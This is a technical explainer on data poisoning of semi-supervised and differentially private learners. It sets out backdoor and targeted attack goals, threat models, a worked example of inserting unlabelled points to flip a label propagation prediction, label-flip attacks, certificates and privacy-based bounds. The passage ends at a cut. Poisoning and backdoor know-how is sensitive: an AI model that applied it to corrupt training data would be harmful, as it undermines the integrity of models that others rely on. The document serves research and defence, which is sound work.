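# Data Poisoning against Semi-Supervised and Differentially Private Learning: What Attacks Need in Order to Succeed

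## How the two kinds of training work, and what an attacker of the data can do

Machine-learning models learn their behaviour from examples. An image classifier starts with arbitrary internal numbers, called parameters, and a training program adjusts them step by step until the classifier's answers fit the pictures in a training set. In data poisoning, an attacker deliberately changes some of the training examples, or adds new ones, so that the trained model behaves as the attacker wants. The attacker may never touch the model itself. The survey *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (Zhao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes poisoning from evasion, in which the attacker leaves training alone and alters the input to a finished model.

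What a poisoner can achieve depends a good deal on how the victim trains the model. Semi-supervised learning uses a small labelled set and a large unlabelled one, so nobody has looked closely at most of its data. Differentially private training adds randomness so that no single record can change the result by much. At first glance, semi-supervised learning seems easy to poison and differentially private training seems hard to poison.

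### What attackers want

An indiscriminate attack, also called an untargeted or availability attack, aims to lower the model's overall accuracy. *Poisoning the Unlabeled Dataset of Semi-Supervised Learning* (Carlini, 2021) gives the example of a spam filter whose accuracy fell to chance after researchers altered 1% of its training data. A targeted attack makes the model misclassify one or a few chosen inputs, such as a particular photograph. A backdoor attack makes the model give a chosen answer whenever an input carries a chosen pattern, called the trigger, such as a faint grid laid over an image. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the taxonomy of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), lists all three.

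Backdoor attackers usually also want the model to stay accurate on ordinary inputs, because an owner who sees accuracy collapse will discard it. *The Perils of Learning From Unlabeled Data* (Shejwalkar, Lyu and Houmansadr, 2022) makes this an explicit part of the attacker's goal. The poisoned data should also pass inspection. The crudest method is to attach a wrong label to an example, which Carlini notes works on networks large enough to memorise their training data but is easy to detect. A clean-label attack avoids this problem because every poisoned example still looks correctly labelled to a human.

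### Budget, knowledge, access and success

Reports of successful attacks are hard to compare because researchers give their attackers very different capabilities. The most obvious difference is the poisoning budget, the amount of data the attacker may change or add. Some researchers state it as a number of records (k) and others as a share of the dataset, which is hard to interpret without knowing which data the share refers to. CIFAR-10, a standard benchmark in this literature, has 50,000 training photographs in ten classes, and a semi-supervised experiment may use labels for only 40 of them. A budget of 0.1% of the training set is 50 images, more than the whole labelled set. Shejwalkar and colleagues describe their 0.2% budget as a share of the unlabelled data in one place and of all the training data in another. These two amounts are nearly equal when so few records have labels, but they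 would differ by a factor of two if half the records did.

Attacks also differ in what the attacker is assumed to know. In *Data Poisoning against Differentially-Private Learners*, Ma, Zhu and Hsu (2019) assume an attacker who knows the complete training set and the learning algorithm, including the distribution of its random noise, but not the actual noise draw. Carlini's attacker knows the type of network, the training algorithm and some of the labelled examples. Shejwalkar and colleagues assume an attacker who knows much less. This attacker has no training data and does not know the network's architecture, but does know the classes and the semi-supervised algorithm. These assumptions matter when judging results, because an attack is more worrying if it needs little knowledge, and a defence is more valuable if it holds against an attacker who knows nearly everything.

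An attacker's access to the data is separate from the attacker's knowledge. Someone who uploads pictures to the web, hoping that a model's owner will collect them, controls the pictures but not the labels. *Rethinking Backdoor Data Poisoning Attacks in the Context of Semi-Supervised Learning* (Connor and Emanuele, 2022) bases its threat model on this restriction. In the general setting of Ma and colleagues, the attacker may alter the features or labels of existing records, add records, or delete them. Adding to a scraped collection requires only an internet connection, whereas editing somebody else's records would normally require a break-in or an insider.

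Studies measure an attack's success in different ways. For a backdoor, the attack success rate is the share of triggered test inputs from other classes that the model assigns to the attacker's class. For a targeted attack, it is the share of attempts in which the chosen input receives the chosen label. Ma and colleagues define a cost, such as the squared distance between the trained parameters and the attacker's preferred ones, or the prediction error on a chosen set of examples. Their attacker tries to lower this cost, averaged over the learner's random noise. An attacker might halve the cost without changing any classification, so a reduction in cost does not translate into a success rate.

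### Semi-supervised learning, step by step

Labels are expensive. ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, cost several million dollars to collect, according to an estimate that Carlini cites. Semi-supervised learning is meant to reduce the number of labels needed by training on a few labelled images and many unlabelled ones. *FixMatch* (Sohn, Berthelot and colleagues, 2020) describes a fairly simple algorithm for this, which classifies about 95% of CIFAR-10's test images correctly after training with 250 labels.

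Each training step of FixMatch uses a batch of labelled images (64 in the main experiments) and a batch of unlabelled images seven times as large. For each labelled image, the program computes a loss, which measures how wrong the model's answer is. This loss is usually cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct label. It is zero when that probability is 1 and grows as the probability shrinks. L_labelled is the average loss over the labelled batch.

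For each unlabelled image the program makes two altered copies. The weak copy differs little from the original: a small shift and, half the time on most datasets, a left-right flip. The strong copy carries heavy random distortions. The model processes the weak copy and returns a probability for each class. If the highest of these reaches a confidence threshold τ, which Sohn and colleagues set at 0.95, that class becomes the image's pseudo-label: the label that the model itself guesses and then trains on. Otherwise the image contributes nothing at this step. The program then takes the pseudo-label as if it were correct and computes the cross-entropy of the model's answer on the strong copy. Over n unlabelled images u this gives

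L_unlabelled = (1/n) Σ 1[max q(u) ≥ τ] · H(ŷ(u), p(u))

where q(u) stands for the model's probabilities on the weak copy, ŷ(u) for the pseudo-label, p(u) for the probabilities on the strong copy and H for cross-entropy. The bracketed term equals 1 when the image passes the threshold and 0 when it does not. Training lowers the combined loss

L = L_labelled + λ L_unlabelled

where λ sets the weight of the unlabelled part. Sohn and colleagues use λ = 1 in their main experiments.

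Suppose the model gives the weak copy of an unlabelled photograph a 0.97 probability of being a cat, and the strong copy only 0.60. The photograph passes the threshold, its loss is −ln 0.60, or about 0.51, and the next adjustment raises the 0.60. If the weak copy had scored 0.90, the photograph would have missed the threshold and added no loss. The arithmetic is the same if the photograph actually shows a fox, because no term in the formula compares the pseudo-label with the truth.

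Consistency regularisation trains the model to give the same answer for altered versions of one input. Older algorithms used either this or pseudo-labels, but not both, and did poorly when labels were scarce. In Sohn and colleagues' comparison on CIFAR-10 with 250 labels, pseudo-labels alone gave an error rate of about 50%, and consistency between weakly altered copies gave 54%. FixMatch, which combines the two methods, reduced the error rate to about 5%, though its strong distortions presumably account for some of the improvement.

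Two other algorithms, MixMatch and UDA (Unsupervised Data Augmentation), come up often in the attack literature. MixMatch, introduced in *MixMatch* (Berthelot, Carlini and colleagues, 2019), has no confidence threshold. It averages the model's predictions over two altered copies of each unlabelled image, sharpens the average by raising the probability of the most likely class, and trains on blends of labelled and unlabelled images. UDA, introduced in *Unsupervised Data Augmentation for Consistency Training* (Xie, Dai and colleagues, 2019), resembles FixMatch but trains on sharpened probabilities instead of a single definite label. Xie and colleagues give its confidence threshold on CIFAR-10 as 0.8, although Carlini gives it as 0.95.

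All three use the model's current guesses as training targets for its next update, and this feedback loop is what interests an attacker. Early in FixMatch training, few unlabelled images pass the confidence threshold, so the human labels dominate. As the model grows more confident, more unlabelled images pass and are used in training. An attacker cannot label these images directly but can influence the labels the model assigns by choosing what the images contain.

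### Why unlabelled data gets little review

Owners of semi-supervised models often collect their unlabelled data from the public internet. Carlini mentions an image classifier whose makers took a billion pictures from Instagram. Looking at each picture for one second would take almost 32 years without breaks. Zhao and colleagues say that in deep learning generally, the volume and variety of the data make it impractical to check every sample.

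Carlini adds an economic argument that I find no way around would be too strong a description, since it concerns human review only.

A person who examines an image closely enough to vouch for it could just as easily label it, so reviewing the unlabeled data by hand would eliminate the saving that justifies semi-supervised learning. An automatic filter can screen a large collection with little effort, and Carlini proposes two such filters.

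### Differential privacy

Differential privacy began as a way to protect the people whose records sit in a dataset, and NIST notes that large technology companies and the US Census Bureau have put it to use. Abadi, McMahan and colleagues (2016), in *Deep Learning with Differential Privacy*, give the standard definition. A randomised training procedure M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every pair of neighbouring datasets D and D′ and every set S of possible outcomes,

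Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

Neighbouring datasets differ in one record. The probabilities come from randomness in training, so the guarantee concerns what would happen over many training runs, not any one finished model.

Smaller values of ε and δ mean stronger privacy. If δ is zero, an outcome with a 1% chance on one dataset can have at most about a 1.1% chance on a neighbouring dataset when ε = 0.1, and about 2.7% when ε = 1. When ε = 8, the factor e^ε is nearly 3,000, and the definition allows a rise from 1% to over 99.9%. A nonzero δ allows a small probability that the pure ε guarantee fails. Abadi and colleagues recommend a δ below one divided by the number of records, which is 0.00002 for 50,000 records.

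"Differ in one record" has two meanings in this literature. Abadi and colleagues mean that one dataset contains a record that the other lacks. *Differentially Private Empirical Risk Minimization* (Chaudhuri, Monteleoni and Sarwate, 2009) compares datasets of equal size in which one record has a different value. An attacker who replaces a clean record with a poisoned one therefore makes two changes under the first definition, a removal and an addition, but only one under the second.

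The definition applies directly to attackers who alter data, although it doesn't mention them. Let D′ be the clean dataset, D the same dataset with one poisoned record, and S the set of all models that misclassify a certain photograph. The inequality then limits how much the poisoned record can raise the chance that training produces a model in S. This limit holds whatever the attacker knows, and Abadi and colleagues explicitly allow for an adversary who controls some or all of the other records.

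### Three ways to train privately

Output perturbation is the simplest method. It trains a model in the ordinary way, then adds enough random noise to the finished parameters to mask the largest shift that changing one record could cause. Chaudhuri and colleagues can bound this shift for models such as logistic regression, a simple classifier based on a weighted sum of an input's features, because the loss is convex, or bowl-shaped. With a suitable penalty on large parameters, the loss has a single lowest point that one record cannot move far.

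Objective perturbation adds the noise before training. The program draws a random vector b and minimises the usual loss plus the product b·θ, where θ stands for the parameters. The added term randomly shifts the location of the minimum. Chaudhuri and colleagues found that objective perturbation generally gave more accurate classifiers than output perturbation. *Privacy Loss of Noise Perturbation via Concentration Analysis of A Product Measure* (2025) notes that the traditional version is private only at the exact minimum, which large-scale optimisation rarely reaches. A later variant extends the guarantee to approximate minima.

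Neither proof carries over to deep neural networks, whose losses are not convex. Abadi and colleagues point out that nobody has a useful, tight account of how a network's final parameters depend on its data, and that noise sized for the worst case would ruin the model. Their answer is DP-SGD, which limits each example's influence during training. SGD is stochastic gradient descent, the standard training method, and a gradient is a list of numbers that shows how the loss would change with each parameter. At each step DP-SGD

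1. picks a random group of examples and computes a separate gradient g for each;
2. clips each gradient to a maximum length C, by dividing it by max(1, ‖g‖/C);
3. adds up the clipped gradients, adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σC, and divides by the group size;
4. moves the parameters a little way against the result.

With C = 1, a gradient of length 10 shrinks to length 1, and one of length 0.5 is unchanged. An attacker can thus still choose the direction of a poisoned example's gradient, but its length after clipping cannot exceed C. The noise grows in proportion to C. *Lap2* (2026), a paper on a variant of DP-SGD, observes that DP-SGD keeps clipping separate from the calculation of the privacy loss.

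 In DP-SGD, in other words, the value of ε depends on σ, the sampling rate and the number of steps, and not on C.

Each training step adds to the total privacy loss, and the bound ε on that total depends heavily on how the losses are added up. For a run of 10,000 steps, each on 1% of the data, with σ = 4 and δ = 0.00001, Abadi and colleagues get ε ≈ 9.34 from an older theorem and ε ≈ 1.26 from their own accounting method. The training is the same in both cases, but the factor e^ε drops from more than 11,000 to about 3.5. A stated ε is a proven upper bound, and the real influence of a record may be well below it.

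*Differential Privacy in Machine Learning*, a 2025 survey, reports that DP-SGD often makes models markedly less accurate and is highly sensitive to settings such as the clipping threshold and the amount of noise. This complicates attack experiments, because a private model may misclassify an input even without an attack.

### Opposite treatment of a single record

The two kinds of training are sometimes combined. Berthelot and colleagues used MixMatch within PATE, a private method in which several teacher models, trained on sensitive data, label some further examples by noisy vote. A student model then learns from those labels and from unlabelled data. For poisoning, though, the contrast between the two kinds of training matters more. In FixMatch, the labelled and unlabelled losses are both averages, and with λ = 1 they count equally. Once nearly all the unlabelled images pass the threshold,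 unreviewed data carries about half the weight in the loss, with the model's own predictions as its labels.

Ma and colleagues propose differential privacy as a general defence against poisoning because it limits the influence of every record, reviewed or not. The limit is a factor of e^ε for one changed record and loosens to e^(kε) for k changed records, so the strength of the defence depends on how many records the attacker can change.

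## Mathematical analysis: why added unlabelled points can change a label

In graph-based semi-supervised learning, an older family of methods, a single formula gives every predicted label, so we can calculate exactly how an added unlabelled point changes the predictions. Predicting how a FixMatch network will label a given photograph requires running the training.

### Label propagation

The best-known method in this family is label propagation. It treats every example, labelled or not, as a node in a graph and joins each pair of nodes by an edge whose weight falls with distance. A common choice is

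W_ij = exp(−(d_ij/σ)²)

where d_ij is the distance between examples i and j and σ is a length that the model's owner chooses. Two examples at distance σ share an edge of weight 0.37. At 3σ the weight is about 0.0001.

With two classes, the labelled nodes have fixed values of +1 or −1. Label propagation then finds the values f for the unlabelled nodes that minimise

½ Σ W_ij (f_i − f_j)²

A heavy edge between nodes with different values adds a lot to this sum, so close neighbours end up with similar values. At the minimum, each unlabelled node's value is the weighted average of its neighbours' values. Solving all these equations together gives

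f_U = (D_UU − W_UU)^(-1) W_UL y_L

Here U stands for the unlabelled nodes, L for the labelled ones and y_L for the known labels. W_UU holds the edge weights among unlabelled nodes, and W_UL those between unlabelled and labelled nodes. D_UU is a diagonal matrix of each unlabelled node's total edge weight. The sign of f gives the predicted class.

An attacker who adds unlabelled examples changes W and D but not y_L. Every predicted value is still a weighted average of the human labels, so the added points can only change how much each existing label counts at a particular node, not introduce a new label.

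### A worked path

The numbers in this example are invented. An edge of weight 0.05, which corresponds to a distance of about 1.7σ, connects the target to a labelled point of its true class (+1). A labelled point of the wrong class (−1) lies 4σ from the target. The attacker places unlabelled points at equal intervals on the line between the target and the wrong-class point. For simplicity, the calculation includes only the target's edge to the true-class point and the edges between consecutive points on the path.

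With no inserted point, the wrong-class label reaches the target through a single edge of weight exp(−16), about 10^-7, which is negligible. One inserted point at the midpoint creates two edges of length 2σ, each with weight exp(−4), about 0.018. The inserted point takes the average of its two neighbours' values, (f − 1)/2, where f is the target's value. Substituting this into the target's equation shows that the two edges together act like one direct edge of weight 0.018/2, or 0.009. More generally, n equal edges in a row act like one edge with 1/n of their individual weight, just as electrical resistances in series add up.

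The target's value is then (0.05 − w)/(0.05 + w), where w is the path's effective weight.

| Inserted points | Length of each edge | Weight of each edge | Effective weight of the path | Target's value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4σ | 0.0000001 | 0.0000001 | +1.00 |
| 1 | 2σ | 0.018 | 0.009 | +0.69 |
| 2 | 1.33σ | 0.169 | 0.056 | −0.06 |
| 3 | σ | 0.368 | 0.092 | −0.30 |
| 5 | 0.67σ | 0.641 | 0.107 | −0.36 |

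Inserting two unlabelled points flips the label. The added points split a long edge into a path of shorter ones. This works because an edge's weight falls exponentially with the square of its length, whereas adding edges to the path only divides its effective weight by their number. A path of two short edges therefore has a much larger effective weight than one long edge.

Two inserted points change the label by only a small margin, and three give a larger one. With two, the ignored edges could reverse the change if the true-class point is close enough to the path to influence the inserted points as well. In this simplified graph, the path's weight peaks at 0.107 with five inserted points, so a single path could not change the label of a target whose connection to its own class has a greater weight. The attacker would need several parallel paths, and the number of inserted points needed would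 grow with the strength of the target's correct connections. The attacker must also know, at least roughly, the positions of the two end points and the value of σ.

### Bridges between clusters

The idea of inserting points into a gap comes from attacks on clustering, which groups examples without labels. In *Is Data Clustering in Adversarial Settings Secure?* (2013), Biggio, Pillai and colleagues credit the idea to a 2008 paper by Dutrisac and Skillicorn and study single-linkage clustering, which starts with every point as its own cluster and repeatedly merges the two closest clusters. The distance between two clusters is the distance between their closest pair of points, so one point placed midway halves the gap.

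Their attacker knows the data and the algorithm and adds one point at a time, choosing among the midpoints of the gaps between the current clusters. On 990 handwritten digits (0, 1 and 6), damage was already severe when the attacker controlled 0.2% of the data, or about two images. Surprisingly, the bridges hardly merged any clusters. The three original clusters broke into about 33 pieces each, and nearly every piece contained only one digit. After each insertion, the clustering program used the number of clusters that best matched the unpoisoned result, which presumably avoided merging the digits by dividing the data much more finely. Randomly placed points had no effect because each one became a new cluster.

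Merging did occur a year later in *Poisoning Behavioral Malware Clustering* (Biggio, Rieck and colleagues, 2014), which attacked Malheur, an open-source tool that groups malicious programs by what they do when they run. On the tool's original dataset, injected samples amounting to 2% of the data reduced 40 clusters to 5, and 5% left a single cluster. Under a realistic restriction, each poisoned sample had to remain working malware, so the attacker could add behaviours to an existing program but not remove any.

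On a newer collection of 657 programs, the same attack stalled before merging all the clusters. The best available bridge points were too far from the clusters they were meant to join, possibly because the programs had fewer features to manipulate. The worked example assumes that an attacker can place a point anywhere on a line, but there may be no real file at the required positions.

These results do not automatically apply even to other clustering algorithms, as Biggio and colleagues acknowledged in 2013. They thought methods based on averages, such as k-means, might resist poisoning better. *Suspicion-Free Adversarial Attacks on Clustering Algorithms* gives some reason to doubt this for k-means, because it proves that moving one sample near a boundary can change the cluster of other samples that were not moved.

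### Attacks that change the labels

Liu, Si and colleagues (2019) made the first systematic study of poisoning against label propagation in *A Unified Framework for Data Poisoning Attack to Graph-based Semi-supervised Learning*. Their attacker can alter either the labels or the features of labelled examples, but not both, and cannot add unlabelled examples. In the formula, a label attack changes y_L but not the graph. Altering labelled data, which Connor and Emanuele's attacker cannot do, is a stronger power than adding unlabelled data, because labelled sets are small and somebody has normally looked at each example.

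The attacker wants the predictions on unlabelled data to be as wrong as possible overall. Before taking signs, these predictions are K y_L, where K = (D_UU − W_UU)^(-1) W_UL. When the labels are continuous numbers, such as house prices, the attacker adds a vector of changes to y_L, and the length of this vector must stay within a budget. If the attacker does not know the true answers and uses the model's own predictions in their place, the best vector points along the direction that K stretches most, which standard linear algebra can find directly. The problem is harder with the true answers, but Liu and colleagues give a gradient method that reaches the best solution except in a special case that they consider rare in practice.

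For two-class problems, the attacker may flip at most c labels. Finding the best set is NP-hard, meaning that no known method solves every large instance efficiently. A greedy attacker flips labels one at a time, each time choosing the one that does the most damage. Liu and colleagues propose a probabilistic search that gives each label a probability of being flipped, adjusts these probabilities by gradient descent on a smoothed version of the error, and then flips the c labels with the highest probabilities. When c was larger, this search found better attacks than the greedy method on rcv1, a set of news articles.

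The experiments used two regression and two classification datasets, with between 8,000 and about 26,000 examples each. On cadata, a regression set, changing the label vector by about 8% of its length raised the typical prediction error from 0.2 to 0.3, for answers between 0 and 1. On 26,014 images of the digits 1 and 7, flipping three labels reduced accuracy from 98.46% to 50%, which is no better than guessing. (The paper's abstract gives two flips, with 50 labels among 50,000 images.) Flipping labels chosen at random, or by how central their nodes were in the graph, did much less damage.

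More labels made the attack harder. With 1,000 labelled examples, the attacker needed five flips on the digits and about 30 on rcv1 to bring the error to about 50%. Five flips are 0.5% of the labels but only 0.02% of all the images.

Hiding information from the attacker did little to weaken the attack. An attacker without the true labels of the unlabelled data chose almost exactly the same flips, and one who guessed the graph's distance setting wrongly by a factor of eight in the safer direction lost very little on cadata. These are strong results against label propagation, but they do not measure how many unlabelled points an attacker would need. Liu and colleagues also tested changes to the features of labelled images, but they report the size of those changes, not the resulting error rate. *Influence-Driven Data Poisoning in Graph-Based Semi-Supervised Classifiers* (2020) presents a later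 attack that also relies on wrong labels but needs only ordinary matrix operations.

### Proving that a prediction will hold

A certificate is a proven limit on what any attacker with a given budget can do to a particular model or prediction. A failed attack is weaker evidence of robustness, because a better attack might succeed. For a single label propagation prediction, the formula gives an exact certificate with little extra computation if the attacker can only flip labels. The target's value is a weighted sum of labels, and flipping a label with weight 0.15 moves the sum by 0.30. Suppose the value is +0.5 and the two largest weights among the labels that support the prediction are 0.15 and 0.12. One flip leaves the value at +0.20 or higher, but two can bring it to −0.04, so the prediction is guaranteed to withstand one flip but not two. This calculation doesn't work for inserted points,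 because they change the weights.

Graph neural networks are harder to certify. They learn from the labelled nodes how to combine each node's features with those of its neighbours, so changing a label alters the training. In *Exact Certification of (Graph) Neural Networks Against Label Poisoning* (2024), Sabanayagam, Gosch and colleagues handle this by considering infinitely wide networks. With a suitable loss, training such a network is equivalent to training a support vector machine, a simpler classifier with a convex loss, using a fixed measure of similarity between examples. They replace the training process with the equations that its solution must satisfy, then rewrite the attacker's problem as a linear optimisation problem in which some variables must be whole numbers. A solver can find the worst possible set of label flips, so the certified bound matches the most damage an attacker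 could do.

On a small social network, they found that flipping one label could reduce a graph neural network's accuracy by 50%. The certificates also showed plateaus at intermediate budgets, where extra flips did little further harm. However, the calculation grows with the number of labels, and *Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning* (Gosch, Chen and colleagues, 2026) puts its practical limit at about 100 to 200 training labels.

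Their own certificate covers larger graphs and ordinary finite networks. The method divides the labels into groups, trains a separate network on each group, and takes a majority vote. Each label belongs to only one group, so flipping it can change at most one vote. If 60 networks vote for one class and 19 for the runner-up, 20 flips leave the vote at 40 to 39 at worst. The prediction therefore survives any 20 flips, and it may survive more, because a flipped label does not always change its network's vote.

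Small groups contain very few labels, which lowers accuracy. On Cora-ML, a standard graph of scientific papers, 80 groups had about 10 labels each, and accuracy fell to around 40%, against about 79% for a single network trained on everything. Gosch and colleagues restored it to roughly 80% by creating pseudo-labels within each group, first by label propagation and then from the confident predictions of the group's own network. The proof still holds because no group uses another group's labels. Pseudo-labels help the defence here, provided that the attacker can change only labels.

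A second version divides the edges and certifies against added or deleted connections. Neither version covers the worked path, in which the attacker adds new nodes, each with edges to many existing ones. Gosch and colleagues cite Lai and colleagues' certificate against injected nodes, which is probabilistic and relies on adding randomness to the graph. This certificate comes closer to covering the path attack, but it protects a specially randomised model, not plain label propagation.

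### Why deep networks fall outside the proofs

The calculation for the worked path relies on edge weights that stay fixed once the data points are in place. A deep network learns its own features, so two photographs may become more or less similar during training, and the poisoned examples affect this too. FixMatch has no edges between different photographs, so any influence of one on another passes through the shared parameters. Its loss is not convex, and the result depends on the random starting point and the order of the batches, so it cannot be computed with a matrix inverse.

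Much of this difficulty disappears in an infinitely wide network, where the similarity between examples stays fixed during training. Sabanayagam and colleagues show that a wide finite network is close to the infinite one with high probability, and that the gap shrinks as the width grows. The certificate is not exact for a network that is not wide enough. Its proof is also for flipped labels and a specific loss, while FixMatch uses a different loss and the attack on it poisons unlabelled images. The voting certificate allows ordinary networks, but it applies to the vote of many networks trained separately.

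Guo, Jia and colleagues (2024) say in *Robust Semi-Supervised Learning in Open Environments* that theory has yet to explain when unlabelled data that do not match the labelled data help a model and when they harm it. The path explains why an attacker might try inserting a series of images blended between two photographs, but experiments would have to show whether this fools a deep network.

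## Mathematical bounds: how many changed records a privacy guarantee can withstand

Differentially private training limits the effect of poisoning on deep networks as well as simple classifiers. The proof uses only the inequality that defines differential privacy, so the limit holds whether or not the loss is convex and however the learner uses its data. But at ordinary values of ε, the limit covers only a few changed records.

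### From one record to k records

Let J stand for the average cost that Ma and colleagues' attacker tries to lower, C for the cost of a single trained model, D for the clean dataset and D_k for the same dataset after the attacker has changed k records. If C is never negative and δ is zero, their first theorem gives

J(D_k) ≥ e^(−kε) · J(D)

The proof has four steps.

1. Change one record, which turns D into D_1. Pick any number a ≥ 0 and consider the set of models whose cost exceeds a. By the definition of differential privacy, the probability that training on D produces such a model is at most e^ε times the probability that training on D_1 does.
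2. The average of a quantity that is never negative equals the area under the curve of Pr[C > a], drawn from a = 0 upwards. If the cost is 3 with probability 0.2 and otherwise 0, the curve has height 0.2 between 0 and 3, and both the area and the average are 0.6.
3. The inequality in step 1 holds at every a, so it also holds for the areas. This gives J(D) ≤ e^ε · J(D_1), or J(D_1) ≥ e^(−ε) · J(D).
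4. Change a second record, then a third, up to k. Each change multiplies the lower limit by another e^(−ε).

Step 4 passes through partly poisoned datasets, which is allowed because the privacy inequality holds for every pair of neighbouring datasets. The same chain of k steps, applied to the probability of an event instead of an average cost, shows that the probability changes by a factor of at most e^(kε), a property called group privacy.

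An attacker who wants to divide the cost by τ therefore needs e^(−kε) ≤ 1/τ, which rearranges to

k ≥ (1/ε) ln τ

The table gives this minimum, rounded up to whole records.

| Cost divided by | ε = 0.1 | ε = 1 | ε = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 7 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 24 | 3 | 1 |
| 100 | 47 | 5 | 1 |
| 10,000 | 93 | 10 | 2 |

At ε = 0.1, the attacker must change at least 24 records to cut the cost to a tenth of its original value. At ε = 8, the theorem doesn't rule out achieving the same reduction by changing one record.

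The table uses the privacy guarantee's own definition of a change. Under Abadi and colleagues' definition, replacing a record counts as two changes, so the three changes listed for ε = 1 correspond to two replaced records, rounded up.

### Errors and probabilities that the attacker wants to raise

Some attackers want the model to have a large error. Ma and colleagues use a negative cost for this case, such as minus the model's average loss on a set of test examples. The theorem becomes J(D_k) ≥ e^(kε) · J(D). Both sides are negative, so the average loss can grow by a factor of at most e^(kε). If the loss is 0.2 without poisoning and ε = 1, changing two records can raise it to at most 1.48.

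For example, if a model trained on clean data misclassifies a particular photograph with probability p, then after k changes to the training records that probability is at most e^(kε) · p. With p = 0.01 and ε = 1, the limit is 2.7% for one changed record, 7.4% for two, 20% for three and 55% for four. For five records the formula gives 148%, which no longer limits the probability. Applying the theorem to the opposite event, a correct classification, gives a limit of 99.3% on misclassification after five changes, but this offers little protection.

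At ε = 0.1 the same photograph has some protection against up to 46 changed records.

The starting probability p matters as much as ε. If the private model already misclassifies the photograph in 30% of training runs, then at ε = 1 one changed record can raise this to at most 82%. With two records, the factor allows more than 100%, so it sets no limit. Private training often lowers accuracy, so the noise that makes ε small can also raise p, and the guarantee is weakest for inputs the model already often misclassifies.

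### What δ changes

DP-SGD normally has a δ above zero. Step 1 of the proof then gains an extra δ at every value of a. When step 2 adds up the area, these extras come to δ times the largest possible cost, so the argument works only if the cost has a maximum, C_max. Ma and colleagues obtain

J(D_k) ≥ e^(−kε) · (J(D) + c) − c, with c = C_max · δ / (e^ε − 1)

or zero, if the right-hand side is negative.

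With δ = 0, no finite number of changed records can reduce a positive cost to zero. If δ is above zero, the theorem rules this out only up to a finite number of changes. Suppose the maximum cost is 1, the clean cost is 0.5, ε = 1 and δ = 0.00001. With 11 changed records, the cost must still be at least 0.0000025. With 12, the lower bound is negative, so the theorem no longer rules out a cost of zero. At ε = 0.1, with the other values unchanged, this first happens at 86 records.

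This weakness has almost no effect on more modest attacks. With or without this δ, three changed records at ε = 1 cannot lower the cost from 0.5 to below about 0.025. The extra term matters only when the protected quantity is extremely small.

For negative costs, the corresponding limit is the larger of e^(kε) · (J(D) − c) + c and −C_max. Ma and colleagues state the theorem correctly, but the exponent in their printed proof has a minus sign where it should have a plus.

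### A count that reaches the limit

A simple example shows that no value smaller than e^(kε) works in a bound that holds for all private procedures.

Suppose a hospital wants to publish how many of its patients have a certain disease, and the true count is 100. Changing one record alters the count by at most 1, and the hospital hides this effect by adding random noise. *The Broader Landscape of Robustness in Algorithmic Statistics* (Kamath, 2024) describes this method, called the Laplace mechanism. For a count, the noise x has probability density (ε/2) · e^(−ε|x|), so it exceeds any positive number t with probability ½ e^(−εt) and falls below −t with the same probability. Publishing the noisy count is differentially private with parameter ε and δ = 0.

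An attacker wants the published number to be at least 100. Let the attacker's loss be 1 if the number is below 100 and 0 otherwise. On clean data, this loss averages 0.5. If the attacker changes k healthy patients' records to show the disease, the count rises from 100 to 100 + k. The published number then falls below 100 only if the noise is below −k, which has probability ½ e^(−kε). For every k, the attack therefore multiplies the average loss by exactly e^(−kε), the largest reduction the theorem permits.

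Raising the probability of a rare event works the same way until the event is no longer rare. At ε = 1, the published number exceeds 104 with a probability of 0.9% on clean data. Changing four records raises the count to 104 and the probability to 50%, which is e^4 times as high. Changing a fifth raises the probability only to 82%, because another factor of e would take it past 100%.

A tighter limit therefore has to use facts about a particular learner. Ma and colleagues suggest this as one possible reason why their attacks on regression models did less damage than the theorem permits, but they also mention that the attacks may not have been good enough.

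### What a large budget does and does not prove

A poisoning budget below the limit is certainly too small for the attack to succeed, but a budget above it may be too small as well. For example, a program that ignores its training data and outputs a random classifier satisfies differential privacy with ε = 0, and therefore also with ε = 8, yet no amount of poisoning affects it. Nobody would use such a program, but it shows that a high ε means only that the privacy guarantee by itself no longer rules out the attack, and is not evidence of vulnerability.

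The limit also depends on the number of changed records, not their share of the dataset. If an attacker can change 0.1% of 50,000 records, or 50 records, the factor at ε = 1 is e^50, or about 5 × 10^21. To guarantee that 50 changed records cannot reduce a cost to less than a tenth of its original value, ε would have to be at most 0.046. If the dataset grows to 500,000 records and the attacker still controls 0.1% of it, the required ε falls to 0.0046.

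Kamath contrasts this with robust statistics, a field that designs estimators to tolerate corrupted data. Group privacy gives meaningful protection for roughly 1/ε changed records however large the dataset is, whereas robust estimators usually tolerate a constant fraction of the records. The simplest example is the median. If the data come from a bell-shaped distribution with variance 1, an attacker who controls a small share η of the records can move the median only by an amount proportional to η. Privacy gives a stronger guarantee for fewer changed records. It holds for every dataset, while the median's guarantee requires reasonably well-behaved data. It also keeps the probabilities of all outcomes close, whereas robust statistics only requires the answer itself to stay close.

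### Private estimators that almost never fail

Under certain conditions a private procedure can withstand changes to a share of its data after all. Georgiev and Hopkins (2022), in *Privacy Induces Robustness*, start from the same factor e^(kε) and observe that e^(kε) · p can stay small for a large k if p is small enough. They divide the possible outputs for each clean dataset into good and bad ones, for example by whether an estimate lies within some distance of the truth. If a private procedure gives a bad output with probability at most p on the clean data, then after k changes the probability is at most

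e^(kε) · (p + kδ)

With δ = 0, this bound stays below 1 as long as k is less than ln(1/p)/ε. At ε = 1, the limit is 4 changed records for a failure probability p of one in a hundred, 13 for one in a million, and 27 for one in a trillion. Beyond these limits, the bound is uninformative. When k is half of ln(1/p)/ε, the probability of failure is at most the square root of p.

The noisy count shows how the changes a guarantee withstands can add up to a share of the dataset. Suppose the dataset contains 50,000 people and a published number is good enough if it is within 500 of the true count. At ε = 1, the probability that the noise exceeds 500 in either direction is e^(−500), or about 10^(−217). If an attacker changes 250 records, or 0.5% of the dataset, Georgiev and Hopkins' formula still gives a probability of failure below e^(−250). A direct calculation gives about half of e^(−250), because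 the changes can move the count by at most 250 and the noise would have to supply the other 250.

ε is the same here as in the photograph example, where the factor set no limit for five records. The difference is that the published count has a generous margin for error and almost never leaves it, while the classifier fails once in a hundred runs.

### How small a failure probability has to be

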